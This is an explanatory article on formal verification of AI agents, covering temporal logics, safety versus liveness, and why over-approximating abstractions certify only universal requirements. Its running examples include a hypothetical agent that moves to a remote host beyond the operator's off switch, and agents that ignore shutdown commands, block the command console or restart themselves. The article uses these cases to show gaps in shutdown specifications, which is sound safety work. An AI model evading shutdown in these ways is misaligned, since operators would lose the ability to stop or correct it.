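# The logical form of AI safety requirements and which of them a sound abstraction can certify

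## Runs, branching futures and abstract models

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets an exactly stated requirement. It was first developed for programs, circuits and communication protocols, where testing covers only a small fraction of possible behaviors. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or moving money. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce requirements on such agents, and found that the dominant language for the requirements is temporal logic, a notation for claims about change over time.

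Requirements on an agent differ in logical form. "The agent never deletes the backups" rules out an event, and "the agent eventually finishes the task" requires one. "It always remains possible to shut the agent down" requires only that an event stay possible, so an agent can meet it even if nobody ever shuts it down. These differences matter because nobody can search through everything a real agent might do. Verifiers search a smaller model instead, and what they can conclude about the agent from a good result on that model depends on the form of the requirement.

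### An agent as a transition system

A transition system, which many authors call a Kripke structure, is a model consisting of a set of states, a set of starting states, the steps from one state to another, and labels for the basic facts true in each state. For a language-model agent, Dantas and colleagues take a state to be the agent's whole configuration, including its memory and its history of tool calls. Steps are actions, and labels are facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Where a state has several steps out of it, the transition system doesn't specify which comes next or how probable each one is. An unpredictable language model can therefore be represented by including a step for each action it might choose.

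Here is an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two items of work, and the user can switch it off while it works on its own machine. For the last item, the agent may move to a remote host that the off switch does not control.

| State | Situation | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2 | working, two items left | working | w1, o |
| w1 | working, one item left | working | d, r, o |
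| r | working on the remote host | working | e |
| d | done | done | d, o |
| e | done, on the remote host | done | e |
| o | off | off | o |
| x | has taken a forbidden action | forbidden | x |

The agent starts in w2. No step leads into x from any other state, so the agent can never reach it. The model includes x so that a requirement such as "never takes a forbidden action" has a state to rule out. The labels record only the agent's status, so w1 and r have the same label even though in r the agent is on somebody else's machine.

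A run is one complete execution, an infinite sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the steps. Other authors call it a "trace", "path" or "execution". If an execution stops, we repeat its last state forever to make the sequence infinite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses the same convention. This is why there are loops at o and e, and a loop at d for a finished agent that sits idle. Every state then has at least one step out of it, so executions that end don't need separate rules.

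The example agent has only five kinds of run. The user may switch it off at once (w2 o o o …) or after one item (w2 w1 o o o …). It may finish locally and idle forever (w2 w1 d d d …), or finish locally, idle for a while and then turn off (w2 w1 d … d o o o …). It may also leave for the remote host, finish there and stay (w2 w1 r e e e …).

### Claims about a single run

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. Four operators do most of the work, each making a claim about a run from some point onward:

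- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later state.
- F p ("finally"): p holds now or at some later state.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later state, and p holds at every state before that one.

On the run w2 w1 d o o o …, F off is true because the agent eventually goes off, and X working is true because the state after w2 is w1. The formula working U done is also true, but G working is false because the agent stops working. On the run w2 o o o …, working U done is false because the agent goes off without finishing. It would also be false on a run of endless work, since U requires that done eventually holds, whereas "until" in English often leaves that open.

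G and F are two sides of one coin: p always holds exactly when it is not the case that p fails at some point, or in symbols G p = ¬F ¬p, with ¬ for "not". The operators also nest. GF p means that p recurs without end, and FG p that p eventually holds for good. Two of the requirements Dantas and colleagues give as examples for language-model agents are G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated, and G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output), under which a check must follow every tool call immediately. (The arrow ⇒ is "if … then".)

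Formulas of this kind make up linear temporal logic, or LTL. A system satisfies an LTL formula when every one of its runs does.

### Claims about the tree of possible futures

From w1, the agent might finish, go off, or move to the remote host, and each of these leads to further possibilities. These possibilities form a tree, with the present state at the root and one branch for every way things could go. A run is a single path through the tree. Claims about the tree itself require two more symbols, the path quantifiers A ("along all runs from here") and E ("along at least one run from here").

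Computation tree logic, or CTL, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in the early 1980s, puts one of these quantifiers directly in front of every temporal operator. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, the lecture for their joint Turing Award, describe the two most useful pairs in plain words: AF p means that p is inevitable, EF p that p is possible. For the example agent in its starting state, with ∨ for "or":

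| Formula | Meaning | At w2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬forbidden | no run ever contains a forbidden action | true | no step leads into x |
| EF done | the agent can finish | true | w2 w1 d |
| AF done | the agent is bound to finish | false | the user may switch it off first |
| AF (done ∨ off) | the agent is bound to finish or go off | true | work lasts three states at most |
| EG working | the agent could work forever | false | work lasts three states at most |
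| AG EF off | wherever it gets to, the agent can still go off | false | no path leads from r or e to o |

Requirements of this form already appear in work on commercial-style agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists thirty requirements for systems in which one agent hands subtasks to others. One of them is AG(request ⇒ AF response), which means that on every possible run, every user request eventually gets a response.

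The last formula in the table, AG EF off, mixes the quantifiers. It says that at every point in every future, some future reaches "off". Clarke and colleagues give the same pattern for a system that can always be restarted, and they note that LTL cannot express it. States d and e of the example agent show why. If we look only at labels, e has a single run, which repeats "done" forever. State d has that run too, since the agent may idle, but it also has runs in which the agent goes off. The labels on the idle run do not show that the agent could have gone off. Since every run from e is also a run from d, every run from e meets any requirement that all runs from d meet. But AG EF off is true at d and false at e, so no condition that is checked on each run separately can be equivalent to it.

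Conversely, CTL cannot express some claims that LTL expresses easily, such as the fairness condition that a step available infinitely often is also taken infinitely often. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both. In his part of the lecture, Emerson grants that linear time is simpler and that the greater expressive power of branching time comes with more complexity. Specialists have argued about this tradeoff for decades.

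### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport's example of safety was partial correctness, meaning that if the program stops, it does not stop with a wrong answer. The example of liveness was termination, meaning that the program does stop. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalled that Robert Floyd had shown how to prove partial correctness and termination for ordinary programs. Few programs made of several cooperating processes are supposed to terminate, so Lamport needed something more general. The names came from Petri nets, an older formalism in which they meant something else.

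Whether a requirement is a safety property in this sense does not depend on whether violating it would cause harm. For example, the requirement that a printer serve requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, while the requirement that a rescue robot eventually reach the casualty is a liveness property, even if lives depend on it.

Lamport gave safety a rigorous definition in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. They define a property as the set of runs that meet the requirement. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. Liveness properties have no such moment, because whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. For example, an agent that has worked for a thousand steps without finishing has not yet violated F done.

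Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of working U done is that the agent does not stop working before it is done, and the run w2 o o o … breaks this at the second state. The liveness part is that the agent is eventually done. A run of endless work breaks this, though no single step is the point of failure. The division is useful because the two parts are proved differently. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity, such as the number of items left, that must keep shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

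Alpern and Schneider's definitions of safety and liveness apply to sets of runs. As the comparison of d with e showed, AG EF off cannot be expressed as a set of runs, so it is not a safety property, a liveness property or a combination of the two.

### Why anyone checks a smaller model

Checking a state graph takes little computation; the difficulty is in getting the graph. Model checking, the method for which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the Turing Award, searches the graph exhaustively and either confirms the formula or, typically, returns a counterexample. For CTL, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph times the length of the formula.

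For programs in general there may be no finite graph, and then no method can always give the right answer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves this for a setting close to that of current agents, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. Suppose a checker could eventually confirm every program that never performs a forbidden action, and no others. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops. The checker could therefore confirm that a computation runs forever whenever it does, which Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out.

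Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Running it for a million steps reveals no violation, but that does not prove that it is safe. If a program does violate a "never" requirement, watching it for long enough will reveal the violation. For a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer", even a violation cannot be confirmed by watching, because an answer that never comes looks the same as one that is late.

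Rice's theorem (1953) extends the difficulty to every question about a program's input-output behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives from it that every non-trivial alignment property of a general enough AI is undecidable. The derivation is sound, but the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. A particular agent may still be easy to verify, and engineers are free to build one that is. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so about code from an agent that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

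One way to avoid undecidability is to make everything finite. With a limit on the number of steps, every one of Pérez-Acle's requirements becomes decidable, though any checker that is always correct must take essentially that many steps on some program. Model checking is likewise restricted to systems with finitely many states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, which is called the state explosion problem. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. Clarke and colleagues put the limit of a plain state-by-state search at about a million states, and twenty independent yes-or-no facts already give more than that. A language-model agent whose state includes just 1,000 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts.

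In 1983, a showpiece of model checking was a protocol with 20 states. Compact ways of representing sets of states have since greatly increased the number that can be checked, and abstraction increases it further. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) combined the two to verify an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

### Building the abstraction

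An abstraction is a smaller model in which each state stands for a group of states of the real system. The obvious way to group the example agent's states is by status alone: W = {w2, w1, r} for working, D = {d, e} for done, O = {o} for off and X = {x} for forbidden. (The state X is unrelated to the operator X.) All the states in a group have the same label, so the group can have that label too.

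Under the rule Clarke and colleagues set out in the 1994 paper, one group has a step to another whenever at least one member of the first has a real step to at least one member of the second. Likewise, a group is a starting state if any member is, so W is the starting state here. The eleven real steps give seven abstract ones.

| Abstract step | Real steps behind it |
|---|---|
| W→W | w2→w1, w1→r |
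| W→D | w1→d, r→e |
| W→O | w2→o, w1→o |
| D→D | d→d, e→e |
| D→O | d→o |
| O→O | o→o |
| X→X | x→x |

A may step requires at least one member of the group to be able to take it, whereas a must step requires every member to be able to. The step D→O is a may step because an agent in d can go off, although an agent in e never can.

Every run of the real agent has a counterpart in this model, obtained by replacing each state with its group. The first group is a starting state because the first real state was one. For each real step from s to t, the rule adds a step from the group of s to the group of t, so the new sequence uses only steps that the abstraction has. The labels also match at every position. For instance, w2 w1 r e e e … becomes W W W D D D …, and w2 w1 d o o o … becomes W W D O O O …. The same argument holds for any grouping of any transition system, provided that the members of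 a group share their labels. This relation between the two models, in which every step of the real one has a matching step in the abstract one, is called a simulation.

The abstraction also contains runs that the real agent cannot produce. In W W W W …, the agent works forever. In W D D D …, it finishes two items in one step. In W W W O O O …, it is switched off after three working states, by which time the real agent would be on the remote host, out of reach of the switch. These extra runs arise because the group W does not record how far the agent has got, so the abstraction can combine steps from different members of the group. A model that allows every run of the real system and possibly more is an over-approximation of it.

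The number of extra runs depends on how the states are grouped. Grumberg's lecture slides, *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*, use a program with one integer variable that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up or down by 1 at every step, so it has infinitely many states. Grouping the numbers into even and odd gives a model with two states that alternate, and it has no extra runs. Grouping them into negative, zero and positive gives a model with three states, and one of its runs goes positive, positive, zero. The program has no such run, because it would have to start at 1 and move to 2, from which it cannot reach 0 in one step.

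The table above came from a complete list of the agent's real steps, which nobody has for a large system. Grumberg explains in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* that verifiers instead derive the abstract steps from the program text, by working out what each instruction can do to the groups. When the exact answer is too hard to compute, they include any step they can't rule out. The result may have more steps than the rule requires, but it includes all the required ones, so the argument about runs still holds. Nobody can work out a language model's next choice from its program text or weights, but a verifier can apply the same approach more broadly and let the model pick any action that the surrounding software makes available. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called AgentVerify that treats the model in much this way, as a component that could give any answer within a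 fixed state machine.

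## Writing a requirement as a formula and finding its form

Someone must write a rule as a formula before anyone can check it, and ordinary English often allows several formulas. In Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook, an Amazon vice president who works on mathematical proofs about software, gives the example of a rule that an agent's calls to two procedures, p and q, should strictly alternate. If the agent calls p and then never calls q, it has kept the rule on one reading, because no two calls came in the wrong order, but broken it on another, because a call to q was due. Cook says that getting groups of people to agree on what a rule means is among the field's biggest challenges, and that Amazon faced it while settling the exact meaning of its cloud access policies.

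People who write specifications also leave rules out. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) describes a specification for programs that share a resource. It requires that no two programs use the resource at once, but not that a waiting program ever gets its turn, so a system in which no program ever uses the resource satisfies it. Likewise, an agent that does nothing satisfies a requirement never to delete the backups. Manna and Pnueli suggest sorting requirements into types and checking, for each type, whether the system needs such a requirement and whether the specification already includes one.

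These questions sort the requirements one might place on an agent:

1. Could one run, taken by itself, breach the requirement? If so, it is a requirement on runs, and only question 2 remains. If not, go to question 3.
2. Would the breach be visible after finitely many steps? If it always would, the requirement is a safety property. If no finite beginning is ever enough to establish a breach, it is a liveness property. Many requirements are a mixture.
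3. Must something remain possible, whether or not it ever happens?
4. Does it matter who can bring the thing about?
5. Does the requirement concern what somebody knows?
6. Does it compare runs with one another?
7. Does it concern what ought to happen, so that it stays in force even after someone has breached it?

More than one of the last five can apply to the same requirement. For example, "The operator can always switch the agent off" is about both possibility and who has the power.

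### One run or several

One way to answer the first question is to ask what evidence would show that a system violates the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A recording of one run in which the system does this proves a violation. They contrast this rule with noninterference, a confidentiality rule under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. No single recording can prove a violation of noninterference, because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system also has a run without those commands that looks the same to users with low clearance.

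The same English sentence can state a requirement on each execution separately or on all executions together. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a mean response time of under one second. Suppose that 99 executions average half a second, one averages 20 seconds, and all have the same number of requests. The overall mean is about 0.7 seconds, so the system meets the requirement if it applies to all executions together but fails it if it applies to each separately.

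Another, more mechanical test is to combine two systems that each meet the requirement into one that has the runs of both. If the requirement is on runs, the combined system must meet it too, because such a requirement amounts to a list of acceptable runs, and a system meets it when all its runs are on the list. Equal treatment fails this test. A hiring agent that accepts everybody treats two equally qualified applicants alike, and so does one that rejects everybody, but an agent with the runs of both can accept the first applicant in one run and reject the second in another.

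Requirements that something remain possible fail in another way, because deleting steps can break them. In the example agent, EF off is true at w2 but becomes false if we delete the steps to o from w2, w1 and d. No deletion can make AG ¬forbidden false, as long as every state keeps at least one step. An abstraction adds steps, so EF off can be true in the abstraction when the real agent cannot reach an off state.

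Possibility requirements can sometimes be written as comparisons between runs. Clarkson and Schneider point out that sets of runs can carry information about branching if the states record enough detail. If runs list full states and not just labels, AG EF off becomes the requirement that, for every run and every position in it, some run with the same states up to that position is off at that position or later.

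### Exact definitions of safety and liveness

Let a sequence be any infinite sequence of states, whether or not the system's steps allow it. A property P is a set of sequences, and a system has the property when all its runs are in P. Write α for a finite sequence of states, β for an infinite one, and αβ for α followed by β. Alpern and Schneider give definitions equivalent to these:

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
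- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

In the first definition, α marks the point at which the violation becomes irreversible. The only property that meets both definitions is the set of all sequences, which rules out nothing.

The definition of liveness lets β be any sequence, including one the agent cannot produce. F off is a liveness property because "off" can follow any finite beginning. But once the example agent reaches e, it can never go off. The definition still allows the continuation from e to o, although the agent has no such step. Liveness therefore depends only on the requirement and does not ensure that a particular agent can still satisfy it. AG EF off requires that the agent can go off from every state it can reach.

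### Splitting a requirement into its two parts

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the same construction works without topology.

The closure of a property P, written cl(P), is the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in P. The closure contains P, because a sequence in P extends each of its own finite beginnings.

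The closure of P is a safety property. If a sequence is outside the closure, some finite beginning α of that sequence has no continuation in P. Every sequence that starts with α is then outside the closure too, so no continuation of α can undo the violation, as the definition of safety requires.

Now let L be the set of sequences that are either in P or outside cl(P). To see that L is a liveness property, take any finite α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside cl(P), so they are in L as well. Either way, α can continue into L. Finally, a sequence that is in both cl(P) and L must be in P, since L contains nothing else from the closure. Conversely, everything in P is in both. So P is exactly the combination of cl(P) and L. ∎

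The rule "nothing is published until approval is given" is written (¬publish) U approval. A sequence in which neither event ever happens violates the formula, because U requires approval to come. But the sequence is in the closure, because approval could still follow any finite beginning of it. A sequence with a publication before any approval is outside the closure, because nothing later can undo the violation. The safety part is therefore "no publication before approval", written (¬publish) W approval, where W ("weak until") is like U except that the second event need not happen. The construction gives "approval eventually comes, or something is published before approval" as the liveness part. The simpler F approval works equally well, since the safety part already rules out early publication.

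The agent can satisfy the safety part by holding back a document, but only the reviewer can satisfy the liveness part by approving it. A verifier who tries to prove the formula with U for the agent alone will therefore get a counterexample in which the reviewer never replies. The English sentence usually means only the safety part, so W is the better translation. The formula with W still lets the agent publish anything after one approval. A separate formula for each document x, (¬publish x) W (approve x), prevents this.

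The closure should be taken of the whole requirement, because examining its parts separately can miss that together they form a safety property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For example, "never takes a forbidden action" is equivalent to the conjunction of "never takes one, or ends up in d for good" and "never takes one, or ends up in o for good". No sequence can end up in both d and o for good, so the two properties together rule out forbidden actions, yet no finite execution violates either one.

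Software can split many requirements into a safety part and a liveness part. As Manolios and Trefler recount, Alpern and Schneider later showed how to divide a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences, into one automaton for each part.

Manna and Pnueli classify requirements on runs more finely, by whether a good thing has to happen always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely often (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence). "The agent makes a backup at some point" is a guarantee property, F backup. "The agent checks in infinitely often" is a recurrence property, GF check_in, and "the agent eventually stays in read-only mode" is a persistence property, FG read_only. All three requirements are liveness properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition. An observer can confirm a guarantee property once the good thing has happened,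 but no finite observation can confirm or rule out recurrence or persistence.

The two classifications divide properties differently. (¬publish) U approval is a guarantee property, because once approval has come with no earlier publication, the formula is satisfied whatever happens later. But it is not a liveness property, because nothing that happens later can make up for publishing before approval. Spot, a software library for linear-time formulas, can compute an LTL formula's class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy, so nobody needs to work it out by hand.

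### What "the agent can be shut down" might mean

Requirements about shutdown show how far apart the readings of one sentence can be. Let "command" be true in a state where the operator has just ordered a shutdown. Here are five formulas that someone might write:

- EF off: from the start, some run reaches off.
- AG EF off: from every reachable state, some run reaches off.
- AG(command ⇒ AF off): after every command, the agent is bound to go off eventually.
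- AG(command ⇒ AF≤k off): after every command, the agent is bound to go off within k steps.
- ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off: the operator has a way to get the agent off.

The last formula comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) explains that ATL generalizes CTL by replacing the quantifiers A and E with the brackets ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ around a group of parties, and that the formula is true when the group has a joint strategy that enforces what follows the brackets. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) states the condition that matters most for shutdown, which is that the strategy must work whatever strategies the other parties choose.

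No two of these formulas are equivalent. Consider six agents, with k set to 10:

| Agent | EF off | AG EF off | AG(command ⇒ AF off) | AG(command ⇒ AF≤10 off) | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no switch and no way to receive commands | false | false | true | true | false |
| The example agent | true | false | true | true | true |
| Chooses after each command whether to obey | true | true | false | false | false |
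| Obeys, but first tidies up for 50 steps | true | true | true | false | true |
| Obeys at once, but decides whether the console accepts commands | true | true | true | true | false |
| Ignores commands, but the operator can cut the power | true | true | false | false | true |

The example agent satisfies only one of the first two formulas, because the operator's switch stops working once the agent moves to the remote host. The agent's value in the last column assumes that flipping the switch takes effect before the agent's next step, so an operator who acts at the start succeeds. In r, the operator has no strategy that succeeds. The requirement AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off also covers later states, and the example agent fails it.

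The first two agents meet both requirements about commands only because no command occurs in them. An agent with no off switch would pass for the same reason. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it is a good reason not to use either formula alone.

The third agent can always go off, so AG EF off is true, but it can also decline forever. The fourth always goes off eventually after a command, but not always within ten steps. If the system has finitely many states, "eventually" does imply some bound. When every run from a command reaches off, no run can visit a state twice before then, because it could repeat that loop forever. The agent must therefore go off within as many steps as there are states, though for a system with 10¹⁰⁰ states that bound is too large to be useful. With infinitely many states there may be no bound, for instance if the agent can pick any number of files to tidy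 before it stops.

Bounded response is a safety property, since a breach is visible as soon as the deadline passes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a real system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, and "off" here means that the output has stopped. OpenAI also built the system to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. That is a separate requirement, because a deadline that starts with a command doesn't help when no command can get through.

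The fifth agent has the same weakness. It obeys every command that arrives, but it can keep the console closed. A specifier could fix this by adding AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F command, which means that the operator can always get a command through. Together with bounded response, this ensures that the operator can always switch the agent off.

An agent that goes off for one step and then restarts itself could meet all five formulas in the table, because none of them requires it to stay off. The formula AG(command ⇒ AF AG off) excludes such an agent by requiring that every command lead to a point from which the agent is off permanently.

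### Thirty requirements for agents, sorted again

Allegrini and colleagues summarize their requirements for agentic systems under four headings: liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. The list itself, in the 2026 revision, has six headings, with twelve liveness requirements, ten safety requirements, three constraints on transitions, two requirements each for fairness and reachability, and one for completeness. Of these thirty, sixteen concern the host agent, which takes the user's request and delegates parts of it, and fourteen concern the life cycle of a single subtask.

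By the questions above, completeness and fairness are liveness properties, not separate forms. Allegrini and colleagues describe completeness as the guarantee that the system will find a solution if one exists, but their formula requires only that every user request eventually lead to a plan or to a question about what the user meant. The two fairness formulas require that every call to another agent or tool eventually get a response. All three have the same shape as "every request eventually gets a response", which brings the number of liveness properties to fifteen of the thirty. The fairness formulas would fit better as assumptions about the environment, because they depend on other people's servers, which the host agent cannot force to answer.

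The heading for liveness also includes deadlock avoidance, but Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property. Their reason is that a deadlock, in which no process can move, is an identifiable event. The liveness counterpart is freedom from starvation, where starvation means that a process waits forever while others proceed.

Most of the requirements labelled as safety properties do have that form. For example, the host agent may call only tools and agents that have passed validation. A single call to an unvalidated tool breaches this requirement, and the call is visible when it happens. But Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module exists and works correctly, so a proof of this requirement would not protect against a malicious tool that the module wrongly passed.

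The two reachability requirements are existential. The first, as stated in words, is that the host agent can still end up answering the user from any state the system reaches, which would be written AG EF response. The formula given is EF response, which covers only the starting state. Circular delegation, a danger that Allegrini and colleagues also describe, shows the difference. If agent A can hand a task to B, and B can hand it back to A with no way out, the system can still reply on some run from the start, but not from inside the loop. EF response is still useful because, if replies come only after requests, it excludes a system that never receives a request. Such a system vacuously satisfies "every request eventually gets a response".

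Several formulas changed between the 2025 version and the revision, and the changes show how easily a formula can fail to express its requirement. The language model must build its plan only after the system has discovered which tools are available. The 2025 formula required that whenever tools have been discovered, the next step builds a plan. This reverses the rule, so a system that plans first and looks for tools later can satisfy the formula. The revised formula instead requires every tool the plan uses to be valid in the registry. The completeness formula originally used EX, "in at least one next state", so a system that may silently drop a request satisfies it as long as the system could also have made a plan. The revision uses AF, "eventually on every path", which changes the form from existential to universal.

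The 2025 version also wrote the fairness requirements as FAIRNESS(…). In the input language of the model checker SMV, such a line is an assumption that restricts the check to runs on which the condition holds infinitely often. The check could therefore exclude a run on which calls hang, when that run should count as a breach.

Other problems appear only when one compares the formulas with the life cycle. Allegrini and colleagues allow the user to cancel a subtask at any stage, but one of the 2025 liveness formulas requires that a subtask that is ready and needs outside help eventually be sent to an external agent. A user who cancels it while it is ready breaches the requirement, just as switching off the example agent makes AF done false. The formula for fallbacks avoids this by listing cancellation among the permitted outcomes. Another 2025 formula requires that whenever a subtask is completed,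 its previous state was "in progress". On an infinite run, a finished subtask stays completed, so from the second completed state on, its previous state is "completed" and the formula is false. The formula works only if "previous" means the last different state.

All thirty requirements are written in CTL or LTL, so none can express what a party has the power to do or how one run compares with another. None of the sixteen requirements on the host agent is about switching it off. A specifier who used the seven questions above as a checklist would notice both gaps.

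### Ten requirements and their forms

The table below includes two operators, K for knowledge and O for "it ought to be that". In logic, a party knows something if it is true in every situation that the party cannot tell apart from the actual one. The formula K_overseer remote means that the overseer knows the agent has left the machine. An overseer who sees only the example agent's current status cannot tell r from w1, so in r this overseer does not know that the agent has left. If an agent breaks something and never reports it, the formula G(broke ⇒ F report) is false of that agent, but the rule that it ought to report what it breaks still applies.

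| Requirement | Formula or condition | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never takes a forbidden action | G ¬forbidden | safety |
| It publishes nothing before approval | (¬publish) W approval | safety |
| Approval comes, and the agent publishes nothing before it | (¬publish) U approval | a safety part and a liveness part |
| Every request eventually gets a response | G(request ⇒ F response) | liveness |
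| Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop | G(stop ⇒ F≤35s halted) | safety (bounded response) |
| It always remains possible for the agent to go off | AG EF off | recoverability |
| The operator can always get the agent off, whatever it does | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | strategic ability |
| Secret data make no difference to public output | any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs | hyperproperty |
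| The overseer always knows when the agent is on the remote host | AG(remote ⇒ K_overseer remote) | knowledge |
| An agent that breaks something ought to report it | AG(broke ⇒ O report) | norm |

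## Which requirements carry over from the abstraction to the agent

Grouping the example agent's states by status gave an abstraction with four states: W (working), D (done), O (off) and X (forbidden). A model checker can evaluate any CTL formula on it. Here are the results for three requirements, next to what is true of the agent, which is small enough to check by hand:

| Requirement | Abstraction | Agent |
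|---|---|---|
| AG ¬forbidden | true: no step leads from W, D or O to X | true |
| AF (done ∨ off) | false: the run W W W … never leaves W | true: work lasts three states at most |
| AG EF off | true: W and D both have a step to O | false: nothing leads from r or e to o |

For a large system, nobody can fill in the last column. A verifier has only the result for the abstraction and has to tell from the form of the requirement whether it also holds for the system. Anyone who trusted the result for AG EF off would believe they could always switch the agent off, even though it may already have moved to a remote host.

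### Why universal requirements carry over

The exact definition of simulation has three conditions. Let M be the real system and M′ the abstraction, and make some states of M partners of some states of M′. This is a simulation if

1. every starting state of M has a partner among the starting states of M′;
2. partners have the same labels;
3. whenever s and s′ are partners and s has a step to t, s′ has a step to some partner of t.

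Making each state of the example agent a partner of its group meets all three conditions.

The requirements that carry over are those in ACTL*, the part of CTL* in which A is the only path quantifier and ¬ appears only directly in front of labels. Without the rule about ¬, negating A could express E, since ¬AF off means the same as EG ¬off. AG(request ⇒ AF response) is in ACTL* because the arrow only puts a ¬ in front of the label "request". Every LTL formula f is also in ACTL*, written as A f, because a system satisfies f when all its runs do.

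The central result, from Grumberg and Long's *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), is that if M′ simulates M, every ACTL* formula true of M′ is also true of M. The proof is by induction, from shorter formulas to longer ones. It shows that any formula true at an abstract state is true at each of that state's partners, and that any claim true of an abstract run is true of any real run whose state at each position is a partner of the abstract run's state there.

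- **Labels.** Partners have the same labels, so p or ¬p is true at both or at neither.
- **And, or.** If both parts of f ∧ g are true at the abstract state, both are true at its partner by the induction. The same reasoning covers ∨.
- **Temporal operators.** Suppose p U q is true of the abstract run. Then q is true at some position, and p is true at all earlier ones. The real run has partners at the same positions, so p and q are true there too. X and W work in the same way, and F and G are special cases of U and W.
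- **The quantifier A.** Suppose A f is true at s′, and take any run from its partner s. Applying condition 3 to one step after another builds a matching run from s′. Every run from s′ satisfies f, so this one does, and by the induction the real run does too. The real run could have been any run from s, so A f is true at s. ∎

AG ¬forbidden is universal and true of the abstraction, so the four-state model certifies it for the agent.

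### Where the proof fails for E

Suppose E f is true at the abstract state s′, so some run from s′ satisfies f. To conclude that E f is true at s, we would need a real run that matches this abstract one. Simulation doesn't guarantee that such a run exists, because condition 3 only requires every real step to have a matching abstract step.

In the example, EF off is true at D because the abstraction has the run D O O …. The state e is a partner of D, but its only run, e e e …, doesn't match D O O ….

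Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen compare two drinks machines that show the same problem without any infinite runs. In the first, payment leads to one of two hidden states, one that can dispense only cola and one that can dispense only soda. In the second, payment leads to a single state that can dispense either. Grouping the first machine's two hidden states together gives the second machine, which simulates the first. "After payment, both drinks are still available" is true of the second machine, the abstraction, but false of the first, where payment has already determined the drink.

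Existential requirements carry over in the other direction, from the agent to the abstraction. If a real run satisfies f, its matching abstract run does too, so E f is true of the abstraction whenever it is true of the system. Grumberg derives this from the universal case, since the negation of a formula with only E quantifiers is equivalent to a formula with only A quantifiers. An abstraction can therefore refute an existential requirement. If no run of the abstraction reaches D, the agent can't finish its work, and EF done is false of the agent.

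| Form of the requirement | If true of the abstraction | If false of the abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Universal (only A) | true of the system | inconclusive |
| Existential (only E) | inconclusive | false of the system |
| Mixed, such as AG EF off | inconclusive | inconclusive |

When a requirement uses both quantifiers, neither a "yes" nor a "no" from the abstraction carries over to the agent. AG EF off might hold in the abstraction because of a path to off that the real system lacks, or it might fail only at a state that the real system never reaches.

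AF (done ∨ off) and AG EF off fail for different reasons. A proof of AF (done ∨ off) on the abstraction would carry over to the agent, but the abstraction doesn't satisfy the formula. This is the normal outcome for requirements that something eventually happens. Suppose the agent has a run with n working states in a row, and the abstraction has fewer than n working groups. Two of those states must then fall in the same group, so the abstract steps between them form a loop that the abstraction can repeat forever without finishing. The abstraction of an agent that may work for a thousand steps therefore needs at least a thousand working groups, unless the verifier adds something to the model that rules out the loop, such as a quantity that must keep shrinking.

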